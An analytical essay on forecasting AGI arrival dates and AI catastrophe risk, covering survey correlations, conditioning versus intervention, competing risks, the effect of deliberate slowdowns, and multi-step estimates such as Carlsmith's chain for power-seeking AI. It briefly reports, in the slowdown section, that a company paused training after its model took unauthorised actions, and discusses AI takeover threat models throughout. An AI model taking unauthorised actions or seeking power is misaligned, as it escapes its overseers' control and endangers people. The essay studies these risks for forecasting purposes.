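In both columns the risk falls and then rises again. Taylor thought that a sudden takeoff in the United States would make a coup there easier. She put the chance of a coup, given US dominance of the world, at 22% for 2027 and 7% for 2045. But she thought the chance of China dominating the world would rise from 10% to 50% over the same period, and that Chinese dominance would carry a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power. A forecaster who counts a human dictatorship as an existential catastrophe may therefore see less benefit in a late date than one who counts only takeover by AI. These are rough guesses, and Taylor and MacAskill wrote that on another day they might have ranked the dates differently in their wider estimate of how good the future would be.

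### Why comparing people does not answer the question

If early AGI is more dangerous, we might expect people with short timelines to give higher estimates of risk. In February 2026, the organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the year by which AGI was 50% likely. They also asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They defined AGI as AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

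Fifty-nine attendees agreed to share their answers. The median date for AGI was 2033, and the median risk was 25%, with a range from 5 to 95%. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the relationship was weak, with a correlation of −0.25 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.48 to just above zero. A respondent whose AGI date was one standard deviation earlier than average would typically give a risk about six points higher than average. Differences in AGI dates accounted for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

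The 2100 deadline in the risk question may explain part of the correlation, because it lowers the answers of people who expect AGI late even if they think it just as dangerous. The question also covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment. One respondent wrote that most of their estimated extinction risk came from the wider effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

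The choice of respondents probably affected the correlation too. People who expect AGI late have less reason to work on AI safety unless they also think it is very dangerous. That would leave few respondents who expect AGI late and think the risk is low, so the correlation might be stronger in the wider population.

Even a strong and precise correlation would not show how any one person's estimate varies with the date. One forecaster might expect AGI in 2030 and give a 50% risk whenever it arrives, while another expects it in 2045 and gives a 10% risk whenever it arrives. The forecaster with the earlier date gives the higher risk, but neither thinks the date affects the risk. The correlation could also be zero even if everyone agreed with Lifland that later AGI is safer, because people with short timelines might be more optimistic about AI in general.

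*Against a General Factor of Doom* (Heninger, 2022) suggests one way such a correlation might arise. In a survey of climate experts, those who expected the worst damage and had the least confidence in current efforts to limit it were also more opposed to deliberately cooling the planet. Heninger found this backwards, since they seemed to have the most reason to consider other measures. He guessed that they were answering every question from a single general sense of doom, and that people who work on AI risk might do the same when asked about timelines, takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment.

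He had no good evidence for this, and he accepted that some of these answers ought to be correlated. He checked a few pairs of answers from a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. One pair was the chance of human-level AI within ten years and the chance of extinction through losing control of it. None of the pairs looked correlated. However, the respondents were not AI safety researchers, and he could not tell whether they had thought about each question separately or had no settled view.

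Expectations about takeoff can also produce a correlation between early dates and low risk. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* suggests that many people who are not very worried about existential risk expect AGI very soon but superintelligence much later. Adding them to the summit survey would weaken the link between early dates and high risk, although they too might become more worried if they learned that superintelligence was close.

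To find out how a person's risk estimate depends on the date, a survey designer has to ask the same person about several dates, as Lifland did in his thread.

### Learning the date and changing it

Lifland's table gives a 60% risk if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2030 and a 50% risk if it arrives between 2040 and 2060. These are the risks he would expect if he *learned* that AGI had arrived in each period. The risk could be different if someone *made* it arrive then, so the table doesn't show that delaying AGI by about twenty years would cut the risk by ten percentage points.

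The pseudonymous blogger dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, raised this problem for conditional prediction markets, in which traders bet on an outcome and get their money back if a stated condition is not met. Such markets can have the same faults as observational studies. As *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* explains, a 90% probability of A given B means that A is 90% likely if you observe B. You can't infer from it the probability of A if you bring B about, which is usually written P(A | do(B)).

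*Prediction Markets are Confounded* considers a market that estimates the probability of a nuclear attack on the United States if voters elect Hillary Clinton. If an international crisis would both help Clinton win and make an attack more likely, the probability of an attack given her victory would be high even if her victory did nothing to cause one. One proposed solution is for the country to promise in advance to choose its president solely by the market's estimates, so that a crisis could affect the choice only through those estimates. Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed governing by such markets, has argued on Overcoming Bias that critics are wrong to treat their prices like the correlations in ordinary statistical studies. Whoever is right, the proposed solution is not available for AGI, because no government can promise to set AGI's arrival date by a market price.

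The difficulty of building AGI can play the same role as the international crisis. In the invented example below, AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. If it is easy, it probably arrives by 2035 and takeoff is fast. If it is hard, it probably arrives later and takeoff is slow. In both cases, waiting until after 2035 allows enough preparation to lower the risk by five percentage points.

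| | AGI is easy to build | AGI is hard to build |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that it arrives by 2035 | 80% | 20% |
| Risk if it arrives by 2035 | 60% | 30% |
| Risk if it arrives later | 55% | 25% |

If AGI arrives by 2035, there is an 80% chance that it was easy to build, and the risk is 54%. If it arrives later, there is only a 20% chance that it was easy to build, and the risk is 31%. Correct forecasts for the two cases would differ by 23 points, but a government that saw AGI about to arrive in 2034 and delayed it until 2045 would lower the risk by only 5 points, from 54% to 49%. The delay would allow more preparation, but it would not make AGI harder to build or takeoff slower.

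The arguments about early and late AGI divide in the same way. Safety research would continue during a deliberate delay, so the delay itself would allow more preparation. Taylor and MacAskill's point that harder progress leads to both later AGI and a slower takeoff applies only when AGI is late because the technology is difficult, and a treaty would not make it more difficult. Their point about today's methods being unusually safe also depends on why AGI is late. If AGI has still not arrived by 2045, current methods have probably fallen short and something else may replace them. But if a government stopped development just before those methods succeeded, it might later allow developers to finish AGI using the same methods.

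Deliberately delaying AGI can also do harm that would not occur if AGI arrived late only because it was difficult to build. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, began with models in which a decision-maker chooses the launch date and the risk falls as safety work continues, but he then warned that the world has no "knob" for setting that date. A pause might push development towards less scrupulous organisations or into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, ending it could bring an explosive advance more dangerous than steady progress.

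Risk also depends on whether the delay comes before or after developers build AGI. In a more detailed version of Bostrom's model, safety work progresses moderately before AGI exists, then very rapidly for the first few weeks or months once researchers can study the real system. Progress stays fast for about another year and then slows. A launch in 2040 would therefore be safer if developers had built the system in 2038 and tested it for two years than if they had built it in 2040 and launched it immediately. Forecasters who define AGI by what a system can do would date its arrival to 2038 in the first case and 2040 in the second, so the earlier arrival would carry the lower risk in this example.

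In July 2026, Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who had worked together on the scenario *AI 2027*, were among six people who called for a slowdown. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it raises. This claim about the effect of a delay is compatible with his suspicion that AGI would take off very fast if it arrived late. Their plan would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, which would slow takeoff as well as postpone superintelligence.

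To estimate the effect of such a plan, a forecaster has to specify who would cause the delay, how, and at what stage. The question "What is the risk if a treaty limits large training runs for five years from 2028?" is about an intervention, as long as the forecaster answers for a treaty imposed on the world as it is. If they instead imagine learning that governments have signed one, the treaty becomes evidence that those governments are cooperative and worried about AI, which would lower the estimated risk even if the limits achieved nothing.

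## Catastrophes and slowdowns that come before the milestone

A treaty might delay AGI by five years, while a nuclear war could prevent it or put it off for generations. A **competing event** prevents or indefinitely delays the event being forecast if it happens first. War, an engineered pandemic and a permanent ban could all compete with AGI. After AGI arrives, they could also compete with an AI catastrophe. For example, a war in 2040 might destroy the data centres that an AI system would have used to take over in 2045.

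Survey designers often want to set aside catastrophes such as nuclear war, because AI experts may have no useful opinion about them. They ask when AGI will arrive "assuming no other catastrophe happens first". A respondent can take this as an instruction to imagine a world where other catastrophes never happen, or to consider all the futures that might happen and discard those in which a catastrophe comes before AGI. The two readings can give dates that are decades apart.

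### AGI or nuclear war

The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant (2018), in *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes*, illustrated the problem with an imaginary forecaster called Alice. She would expect AGI within 100 years if nuclear war were impossible, and an extinction-level nuclear war within 100 years if AGI were impossible. In both cases, she considers every date in that period equally likely. The two dates are independent, and whichever event comes first prevents the other.

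Alice could give four different answers when someone asks how likely AGI is by year 50.

| How Alice reads the question | AGI by year 50 | Year by which AGI is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore nuclear war | 50% | 50 |
| Say what will actually happen | 37.5% | 100 |
| Assume no war by the year in question | 60% | 42 |
| Assume that AGI comes before any war | 75% | 29 |

If she ignores war, the chance of AGI by year 50 is 50%, because year 50 is halfway through the period. To account for war, she can start with the 25% chance that both dates fall in the second half of the century. In the other 75% of futures, at least one event happens by year 50, and AGI is as likely as war to be first. So AGI comes first by year 50 in 37.5% of futures, and war does in another 37.5%.

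Assuming no war by year 50 excludes the 37.5% of futures with war. AGI has arrived by then in 37.5 of the remaining 62.5 percentage points, or 60%. Assuming instead that AGI comes before any war, at any date, excludes half of all futures. AGI has arrived by year 50 in 37.5 of the remaining 50 percentage points, or 75%.

The last answer is so high because the condition removes late arrivals far more often than early ones. AGI has a 90% chance of arriving before the war if it is due in year 10, but only a 10% chance if it is due in year 90. Among the remaining futures, the probability of AGI by year t is 1 − (1 − t/100)², which reaches one half after about 29 years. Garrabrant gave Alice's median as 33 years, but that is the mean of this distribution.

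Alice's date is early because she is so pessimistic about war, but someone who heard only "29 years" might think she was optimistic about AI progress.

A reader of Garrabrant's post found another odd result. Suppose people will land on another planet in 50 years if all goes well, but there is an even chance of a disaster that would delay the landing by 40 years. The average date is then 70 years away. The worse the disaster, the later the average date, until the disaster is bad enough to count as a catastrophe. Then the condition excludes it, and the forecast drops back to 50 years.

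Alice's numbers exaggerate the problem, because she is certain that war will come within a century if AGI does not. In the earlier worked example, AGI has a constant hazard and a median arrival time of ten years. If we add a 0.5% yearly hazard of a war that would prevent AGI, the probability of AGI within 25 years is 78.7%, compared with 82.3% if the forecaster ignores war. The probability is 83.5% given no war in those 25 years and 84.4% given that AGI comes before war. The wording therefore matters most to people who expect AGI late and think something else is likely to happen before it.

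### How to take war out again

Garrabrant thought most people who hear the question already ignore other catastrophes, and that this is the more useful thing to discuss. He wanted Alice to answer 50 years, and he described a procedure that gets this answer from her beliefs about what will actually happen:

1. Draw a future at random from all those Alice considers possible, in proportion to their probability.
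2. If AGI comes first in that future, record its date.
3. If war comes first, in year t, replace the future with another one drawn at random from those in which neither event happened before year t.
4. If the replacement also ends in war, let t be the year of the new war and draw again. Continue until a future has AGI, and record the date.
5. Repeat all this many times and take the median of the recorded dates.

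Discarding every future in which war comes first is the same procedure without the requirement in step 3. If war comes in year 90, the procedure draws a new future starting from today, and the recorded date will probably be early. Under Garrabrant's rule, the replacement must have reached year 90 without war or AGI, so AGI arrives in the last ten years of the century.

The procedure works for Alice because it leaves her hazard of AGI unchanged. If neither event has happened by year t, AGI is equally likely at any time in the remaining 100 − t years, so its hazard is 1/(100 − t) a year. The procedure puts futures that would have ended in war back among those where neither event has happened, and the same hazard applies to them. Over the first 50 years, the hazard adds up to ln(100/50) = ln 2, which corresponds to a 50% probability of AGI.

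Counting futures gives the same result. In the first draw, AGI arrives by year 50 in 37.5% of futures, and war comes first, also by year 50, in another 37.5%. If the war happens in year 25, AGI in the replacement future is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 75 years, so it has a one in three chance of arriving by year 50. The average chance across all the wars that come first by year 50 is also one in three, so the replacements add a third of 37.5%, or 12.5 percentage points, for a total of 50%.

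Statisticians have used a similar method since 1967 to deal with patients who leave a study before they have the event of interest. *The Kaplan-Meier Estimator as a Sum over Units* (2025) explains that Bradley Efron's method divides the probability attached to such a patient equally among those still under observation at later times. This is one way to understand the Kaplan-Meier estimator, the standard estimate of how many people will have had an event by a given time.

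Another reader of Garrabrant's post suggested weighting each future instead of drawing replacements. The weight should be the inverse of the probability of *no* war before AGI, although the reader proposed the inverse of the probability of a war. A future with AGI in year 90 had a 10% chance of avoiding war, so it gets a weight of 10, while one with AGI in year 10 had a 90% chance and gets a weight of about 1.1. These weights exactly cancel the advantage early dates have from leaving less time for a war, so every date is equally likely again.

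### The same choice in medical statistics

Medical researchers face this problem whenever patients can die of something other than the disease under study. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) discusses a trial of oestrogen therapy for prostate cancer in which some patients died of heart disease. The "net risk" is the chance that a patient would die of prostate cancer by a given date if nothing else could kill him first. The "crude risk" is the chance that he actually dies of it by then. For AGI by year 50, Alice's net risk is 50% and her crude risk is 37.5%.

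The probability of an AI catastrophe by a given date is normally a crude risk, meaning that it accounts for other events that could happen first and prevent the catastrophe. It can therefore fall for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. A drug that caused fatal heart attacks would reduce deaths from prostate cancer, because fewer patients would live long enough to die of the cancer. Similarly, a greater danger of nuclear war lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 without making AI any safer.

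Researchers sometimes confuse the two risks. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research*, which deals with dialysis patients, warns against reading a Kaplan-Meier estimate as the actual probability of an event when other events can come first. The estimate treats patients who had another event as though they still faced the same risk as everyone else, so it gives the probability in an ideal world without those other events.

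Alice's 75% also has a medical counterpart. *How to handle mortality when investigating length of hospital stay* examines ways to measure how quickly pneumonia patients recover when some of them die first. One way is to leave out the patients who died, but the paper calls the practical use of this questionable because it relies on knowing the future. A doctor admitting a patient doesn't know whether the patient will survive, just as a forecaster doesn't know whether AGI will come before a war.

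The statisticians Per Kragh Andersen and Niels Keiding proposed three rules for such problems, which *Interpretability and importance of functionals in competing risks and multi-state models* (2010) summarises. Researchers should not condition on the future, should not treat people as still at risk after they have died, and should "stick to this world". The first rule excludes Alice's 60% and 75%, and the third excludes her 50%, which leaves only the 37.5%.

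That is a sensible standard for a doctor telling a patient what to expect, but too strict for comparing two people's views of AI. If one is more worried about war, their estimates of crude risk will differ even if they agree completely about the technology.

The rule about this world has a good reason, though. *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026) describes a result that Anastasios Tsiatis proved in 1975. It implies that data on which event came first, and when, cannot be used to work out when the other event would have happened. Suppose we could watch thousands of copies of Alice's world. By year 50, AGI would have come first in 37.5% of them and war in another 37.5%. The records would look the same whether AGI had been a day away in every world that war destroyed or impossible in all of them. Without war, though, 75% of the worlds would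 have had AGI by year 50 in the first case and 37.5% in the second.

Garrabrant's procedure uses only the first event in each future, so it would give 50% in both cases. That answer is right for Alice because her two dates are independent. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the assumption of independence untestable. A forecaster can still have reasons to believe or reject it, but those reasons have to come from a theory of what causes wars and what speeds up AI, not from a record of first events.

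### When war and AGI share causes

There are good reasons to doubt that the dates of AGI and war are independent. One reader of Garrabrant's post pointed out that military conflict drove the early development of computers. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, calculated artillery firing tables and ran simulations for nuclear weapons. A new conflict might therefore both bring AGI closer and make nuclear war more likely. Another reader objected that it is unclear what Garrabrant's procedure measures when one event can affect both dates.

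To illustrate the problem with an invented example, suppose the coming decades are equally likely to be tense or calm. In a tense world, an arms race raises the hazard of AGI to 4% a year, and the hazard of nuclear war is also 4% a year. In a calm world, the hazard of AGI is 1% a year and there is no risk of war.

| Question | AGI by year 50 |
|---|---|
| What will actually happen? | 44% |
| What does Garrabrant's procedure give? | 54% |
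| What if war were impossible but the arms race continued? | 63% |
| What if there were no war because the world was calm? | 39% |

The procedure's figure of 54% does not describe any world that a forecaster would want to know about. It is lower than the figure for a world with an arms race and no war because the procedure replaces tense futures mostly with calm ones. By year 20, only 20% of tense futures have had neither AGI nor war, compared with 82% of calm ones. A future in which war breaks out that year therefore has an 80% chance of being replaced by a calm one, where AGI will probably take much longer.

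The reader who raised this objection thought it simpler to ask Alice what she would predict about AGI if she left other considerations out of her model. This question is better because respondents can answer it without imagining randomly drawn futures. But the last two rows show that it leaves open why those considerations are absent. War could be absent because nobody ever launches the missiles, or because the rivalry that might have led to war has ended, and AGI comes much sooner in the first case. Young and colleagues raise the same difficulty in medicine, where a net risk depends on an unspecified treatment that prevents every other cause of death.

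A survey designer can solve most of the problem by specifying what respondents should assume. The designer could ask them to assume that no nuclear war will take place, but that political tensions and military spending will otherwise develop as they expect. Or the designer could ask for the unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 and the probability that a catastrophe prevents it by then. Those two answers are enough to calculate the probability of AGI by 2050 given no such catastrophe.

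### What published forecasts assume

Surveys about AI have mostly used short, vague clauses to rule out disruptions. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–2013 survey of 170 people, most of them AI researchers or people who attended conferences on the subject. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Their median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. In a 2011 survey by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, respondents had to assume that "no global catastrophe halts progress", and their median date for a 50% chance was 2050.

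A pandemic or a long depression could be a major disruption to science without being a catastrophe that halts progress, so the two surveys may have excluded different futures. Neither clause clearly covers a ban on advanced AI, which could leave the rest of science running normally. It is also unclear from the wording whether respondents should ignore disruptions or discard the futures that contain them. Most people probably ignored them, as Garrabrant suspected. For this reason, one commenter on his post expected better wording to hardly change survey results.

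In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 16.5% of respondents chose "never" when asked for the year by which such machines would be 90% likely. Because the clause had them assume that science would continue, this answer should mean that they doubted whether people could build the machines at all, not that they expected a disaster to come first.

Professional forecasters have also mixed their assumptions. Samotsvety's members excluded earlier catastrophes from some answers and included them in others. The AI Futures Project admitted to a similar problem in its August 2026 update. Its supplementary materials had implied that its forecasts allowed for government intervention and other non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters had not thought much about these, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. They decided that all their forecasts would from then on assume progress as fast as is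 technically feasible, which they considered more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were.

Project members' previous dates may therefore have been answers to different questions. The new assumption fixes that and makes disagreements about the technology easier to see. But it also means the published dates are earlier than the forecasters really expect, unless they think a slowdown is impossible.

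The assumption is also becoming less realistic. In September 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one of them, its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. One other leading company had already revealed such a pause. The November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues rule out only a "substantial" slowdown, so they allow for short pauses like these.

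### From a no-slowdown date to a real one

To turn such a forecast into a real-world date, a reader has to add the delay from deliberate slowdowns and allow for the chance that a catastrophe or a permanent ban prevents the milestone. If the length of the delay does not depend on how soon the milestone would otherwise arrive, the calculation is

P(milestone by T) = Σ P(delay = d) × P(milestone by T − d with no slowdown),

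where the sum runs over every possible delay d. An infinite delay represents a permanent ban or a catastrophe, and contributes nothing.

A pause in AI development can delay dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the pause. Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next model by six weeks while other research continued. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a model to estimate that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thought the true delay was slightly longer.

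Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model to develop better ones. Lifland projected that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, by about three and a half to five months.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate how much a waiting period for each new model would delay superintelligence. A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay it by 37 days if it applied throughout takeoff. The delays are small because developers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, but they are more than twice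 as long as the wait because it applies to one model after another.

These estimates are conditional on companies taking particular measures, so forecasting a real-world date also requires the probability that they take them. Macroscopic Ventures commissioned a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, to estimate how long deliberate slowdowns of any kind would delay top-expert-dominating AI. In December, Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* reported the results and combined them with the AI Futures Project's dates. The panel gave a 19% chance of a delay of a year or more. Its forecast implied a median delay of about four months and a mean of about eight.

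Oscar shifted each forecaster's August distribution to match the November update, then added a random delay drawn from the panel's forecast. This made the median date for top-expert-dominating AI seven to nine months later, about twice the panel's median delay of four months. The date moved by more than the median delay because the few very long delays push many early arrivals past the original median date. When arrival dates are spread over several years, the median date moves by roughly the *mean* delay.

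A shift of this size can noticeably change estimates of near-term risk. Oscar gave the example of someone whose probability of reaching the milestone by the end of 2028 falls from 80% to 60% after allowing for slowdowns. If that person thinks the milestone carries a 20% risk of immediate catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe by the end of 2028 falls from 16% to 12%. Allowing for nuclear war makes much less difference over such a short period, because a 0.5% chance per year would lower the 60% probability of reaching the milestone by less than one percentage point.

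Oscar's calculation assumes that slowdowns are equally likely on every timeline, but the panel's answers give some reason to doubt this. Four panellists put the chance that governments would impose at least a month's delay at 25 to 30%, and four put it at 55 to 70%. Those who gave the lower figures tended to expect advanced AI sooner. Governments would have more time to pass laws if AI progress were slow, though they might feel more urgency if it were fast. Oscar expects the extra time to matter more. If he is right, slowdowns would mostly delay AI that was already going to arrive late, and the median would probably move by less than seven to nine months.

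The panellists also disagreed about how long a slowdown could last. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would become a two-year delay ranged from 17% to 80%. Much of the disagreement came from different views on how quickly China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone, and on whether the two countries could reach a deal.

Slowdowns and catastrophes can also share causes. Several panellists thought that an accident caused by AI would make government action more likely, and such accidents are more likely if AI is dangerous. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous, with a 60% risk of catastrophe, or fairly safe, with a 10% risk. A slowdown halves the risk in either case. The chance of a slowdown is 30% if AI is very dangerous and 8% if it is fairly safe, or 19% overall.

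A forecaster who overlooked the connection would use the average risk of 35% for futures without a slowdown and 17.5% for futures with one. Weighting these by 81% and 19% gives a total of 31.7%. But futures without a slowdown are more often the fairly safe ones, and futures with one are mostly the very dangerous ones, so the actual risks are 31.6% and 24.7%, and the correct total is 30.3%. Oscar also warns that combining the figures naively makes the overall risk look too high. In this example the total is off by less than two points. As with early and late AGI, the larger error would come from treating the 7-point gap between the two groups of futures as the effect of a slowdown, which is 17.5 points on average.

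## Multiplying the steps of a chain under one deadline

A forecaster can also split the route to a catastrophe into several steps and estimate each one separately. For a catastrophe by 2070, AI might first have to become powerful enough, then a company would have to deploy it, and then people would have to lose control of it. The forecaster estimates the chance that powerful AI exists by 2070, the chance that a company deploys it by 2070 given that it exists by then, and the chance that people lose control by 2070 given both. With A, B and C for the three steps, each completed by the deadline,

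P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

This rule always holds, and it extends to any number of steps, but the later probabilities are hard to estimate. If powerful AI arrives in 2060, the later steps have only ten years left before the 2070 deadline, so they are less likely to finish in time. But powerful AI arriving by 2070 may also be evidence that the remaining steps are easier than they look today. A forecaster's total will be too high if they ignore the lost time and too low if they ignore the evidence from the early steps.

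### Carlsmith's six steps to 2070

The best-known chain of this kind is in Carlsmith's (2021) report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns advanced, planning and strategically aware (APS) systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Running product |
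|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
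| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the total to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that did not fit every step. He called the estimate highly unstable. When he used low and high probabilities for the steps, the total ranged from about 0.1% to 40%. By May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10%.

Only the 65% is a forecast of when the technology arrives. Dividing the total by 65% gives 7.9%, the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 given that APS systems are feasible by 2070. Carlsmith chose 2070 to remind readers that they or their children would probably live to see whether he was right. His main arguments did not depend on the date.

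### Ten requirements for cheap AGI by 2043

A chain can also estimate the date of the milestone itself. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) entered *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* in the Open Philanthropy contest described earlier. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI. They took the contest's definition of AGI to mean AI that does nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour and is already in use on a large scale. They estimated the probability of each of ten requirements, conditional on the earlier ones, and then did the same for 2100.

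| Requirement | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% | 85% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
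| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by economic depression | 95% | 98% |
| **All of them** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The lowest number is the 16% for running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. At 2023 prices, that much computing would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour, so the cost had to fall by a factor of about 100,000. They expected better chips to cut it by a factor of 10 to 100. The rest would have to come from AGI needing much less computing than a brain. They were so unsure how much AGI would need that they gave equal chances to ten possibilities, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to 100,000 brains or more.

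About ten of the sixteen percentage points come from the case where AGI needs at most a hundred-thousandth of a brain's computation. A reader who raises the probability of that case from 10% to 50%, and shrinks the probabilities of the other nine cases in proportion, gets a 52% chance of meeting the cost requirement and a 1.3% chance for the whole chain.

As of 2026, the paper's estimates for software look too low, at least for work on a computer. AI agents often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They learned to do this largely from recorded human work and simulated practice, which the paper listed as possible ways to avoid slow, real-time learning. Nobody can check the cost requirement until a system meets the full definition, but companies sell the work of today's agents for far less than $250,000 an hour.

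Robots are much further behind, with humanoid robots still mostly in trials. The paper assumed that AGI would have to do about a tenth of the world's work, mostly through robot bodies that last 20,000 hours, which would require about 40 million new robots a year. Many current forecasts of AGI count only non-physical work, so someone can expect that kind of AGI by 2035 and still doubt that AGI as the contest defined it will arrive by 2043.

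The risk of derailment also depends on how soon AGI would otherwise arrive. For war, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 by a 75% chance that it would push AGI past the deadline. If the yearly risk of war is constant, the chance of a severe war within five years is only about 12%. Deliberate slowdowns have become more plausible since 2023, but a slowdown that delayed AGI from 2031 to 2033 would not make it miss a 2043 deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advised readers who expected AGI within five or ten years to use much lower derailment risks.

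### Time used up by the earlier steps

Suppose engineers have to design an AI system and then build enough chips to use it widely. They cannot start building chips until the design is complete. The two jobs take independent, exponentially distributed times, each with a mean of 10 years. The deadline is 20 years away.

The chance that the design is complete within 20 years is 1 − e^(−2), or 86%. Building the chips would also take less than 20 years in 86% of cases, but it starts only after the design is complete, so less than 20 years remain. When the design meets the deadline, it takes 6.9 years on average, which leaves 13.1 years for the chips. Sometimes it takes 19 years and leaves one. Averaged over all these cases, the chance that the chips are ready in time, given that the design was, is 69%. The chance of finishing both within 20 years is therefore 86% times 69%, or 59%. Multiplying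 86% by 86% would overstate this chance as 75%.

The total can also be calculated directly. If x is the deadline divided by the mean time per step, the chance of finishing two such steps in time is 1 − e^(−x)(1 + x). Here x is 2, which gives 59%. Adding more steps to the chain makes the error much larger.

| Steps of 10 years each on average | Multiplying 86% for every step | True chance within 20 years |
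|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 59% |
| 3 | 65% | 32% |
| 6 | 42% | 1.7% |

The error also grows as the deadline gets closer. With a very short deadline, the product is twice the true probability for two steps, six times for three steps and 720 times for six. This is because the steps have to be completed one after another in the available time, even if each would fit on its own.

The problem is smaller when steps can run at the same time. Companies could, for example, start building chip factories before anyone has finished designing the system. Some of Carlsmith's steps take no time. Whether losing power would be an existential catastrophe, for example, is a question about values and the long-term future, so reaching that step late does not leave less time for it. His deadline matters mainly for the time between the arrival of APS systems and humanity's loss of power.

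Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered how delays could make AGI miss their 2043 deadline. If AGI had to learn jobs as people do, through 20 to 30 years of practice, it would miss the deadline even with perfect algorithms in 2023. That practice would fit easily before 2100, so their longer forecast doesn't include a probability for fast learning. They also worried that investors might need another dozen years to see that AGI was worth building power plants for, leaving less than a decade to build them. They thought that if cheap AGI arrived by 2043, it would probably be in the last five years, so even a short interruption could make it miss the deadline.

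### The multiple-stage fallacy

A forecast about Donald Trump is a well-known example of the opposite error. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each stage, which comes to less than 2% for all six. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. At 50% each, his chance of passing the last two would have been 25%, but prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination.

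A low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable. The more likely mistake was to keep using 50% for the late stages, because a candidate who has passed four stages is probably much stronger than he seemed at the start.

In an invented example, a candidate must pass six stages and is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing each stage and a weak one has a 10% chance. Before the race, the chance of passing any particular stage is therefore 50%, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But a strong candidate passes all six stages 53% of the time and a weak one almost never does, so the true chance is about 27%. The correct numbers to multiply are the chances of passing each stage given success at the earlier ones, which are 50% for the first stage, 82% for the second, 89% for the third, and about 90% for each of the others. After four successes the candidate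 is almost certainly strong, and the chance of passing the last two stages is 81%.

The steps in an AI risk forecast can also have common causes. If AGI turns out to be easy to build, it may also be cheap to run, and governments may have little time to regulate it. If careful training does not stop AI systems from seeking power, a $1 trillion disaster is more likely, and such a disaster is more likely to grow out of control.

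People can know the rule for conditional probabilities and still make the mistake. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a blog post that reproduces the original argument, lists the failure to condition first among the errors, and warns that people who do condition still tend to revise their views too little when they only imagine an early success. For example, imagining that Trump has won four stages is much less persuasive than watching him win them.

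Arbital adds that people tend to give middling probabilities, so a long list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, and ten at 90% to 35%. A sceptic may also be tempted to add steps, some of which may turn out to be optional. Trump's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, which never happened because he had already won enough delegates. Arbital quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who concluded that forecasters should not use the method at all.

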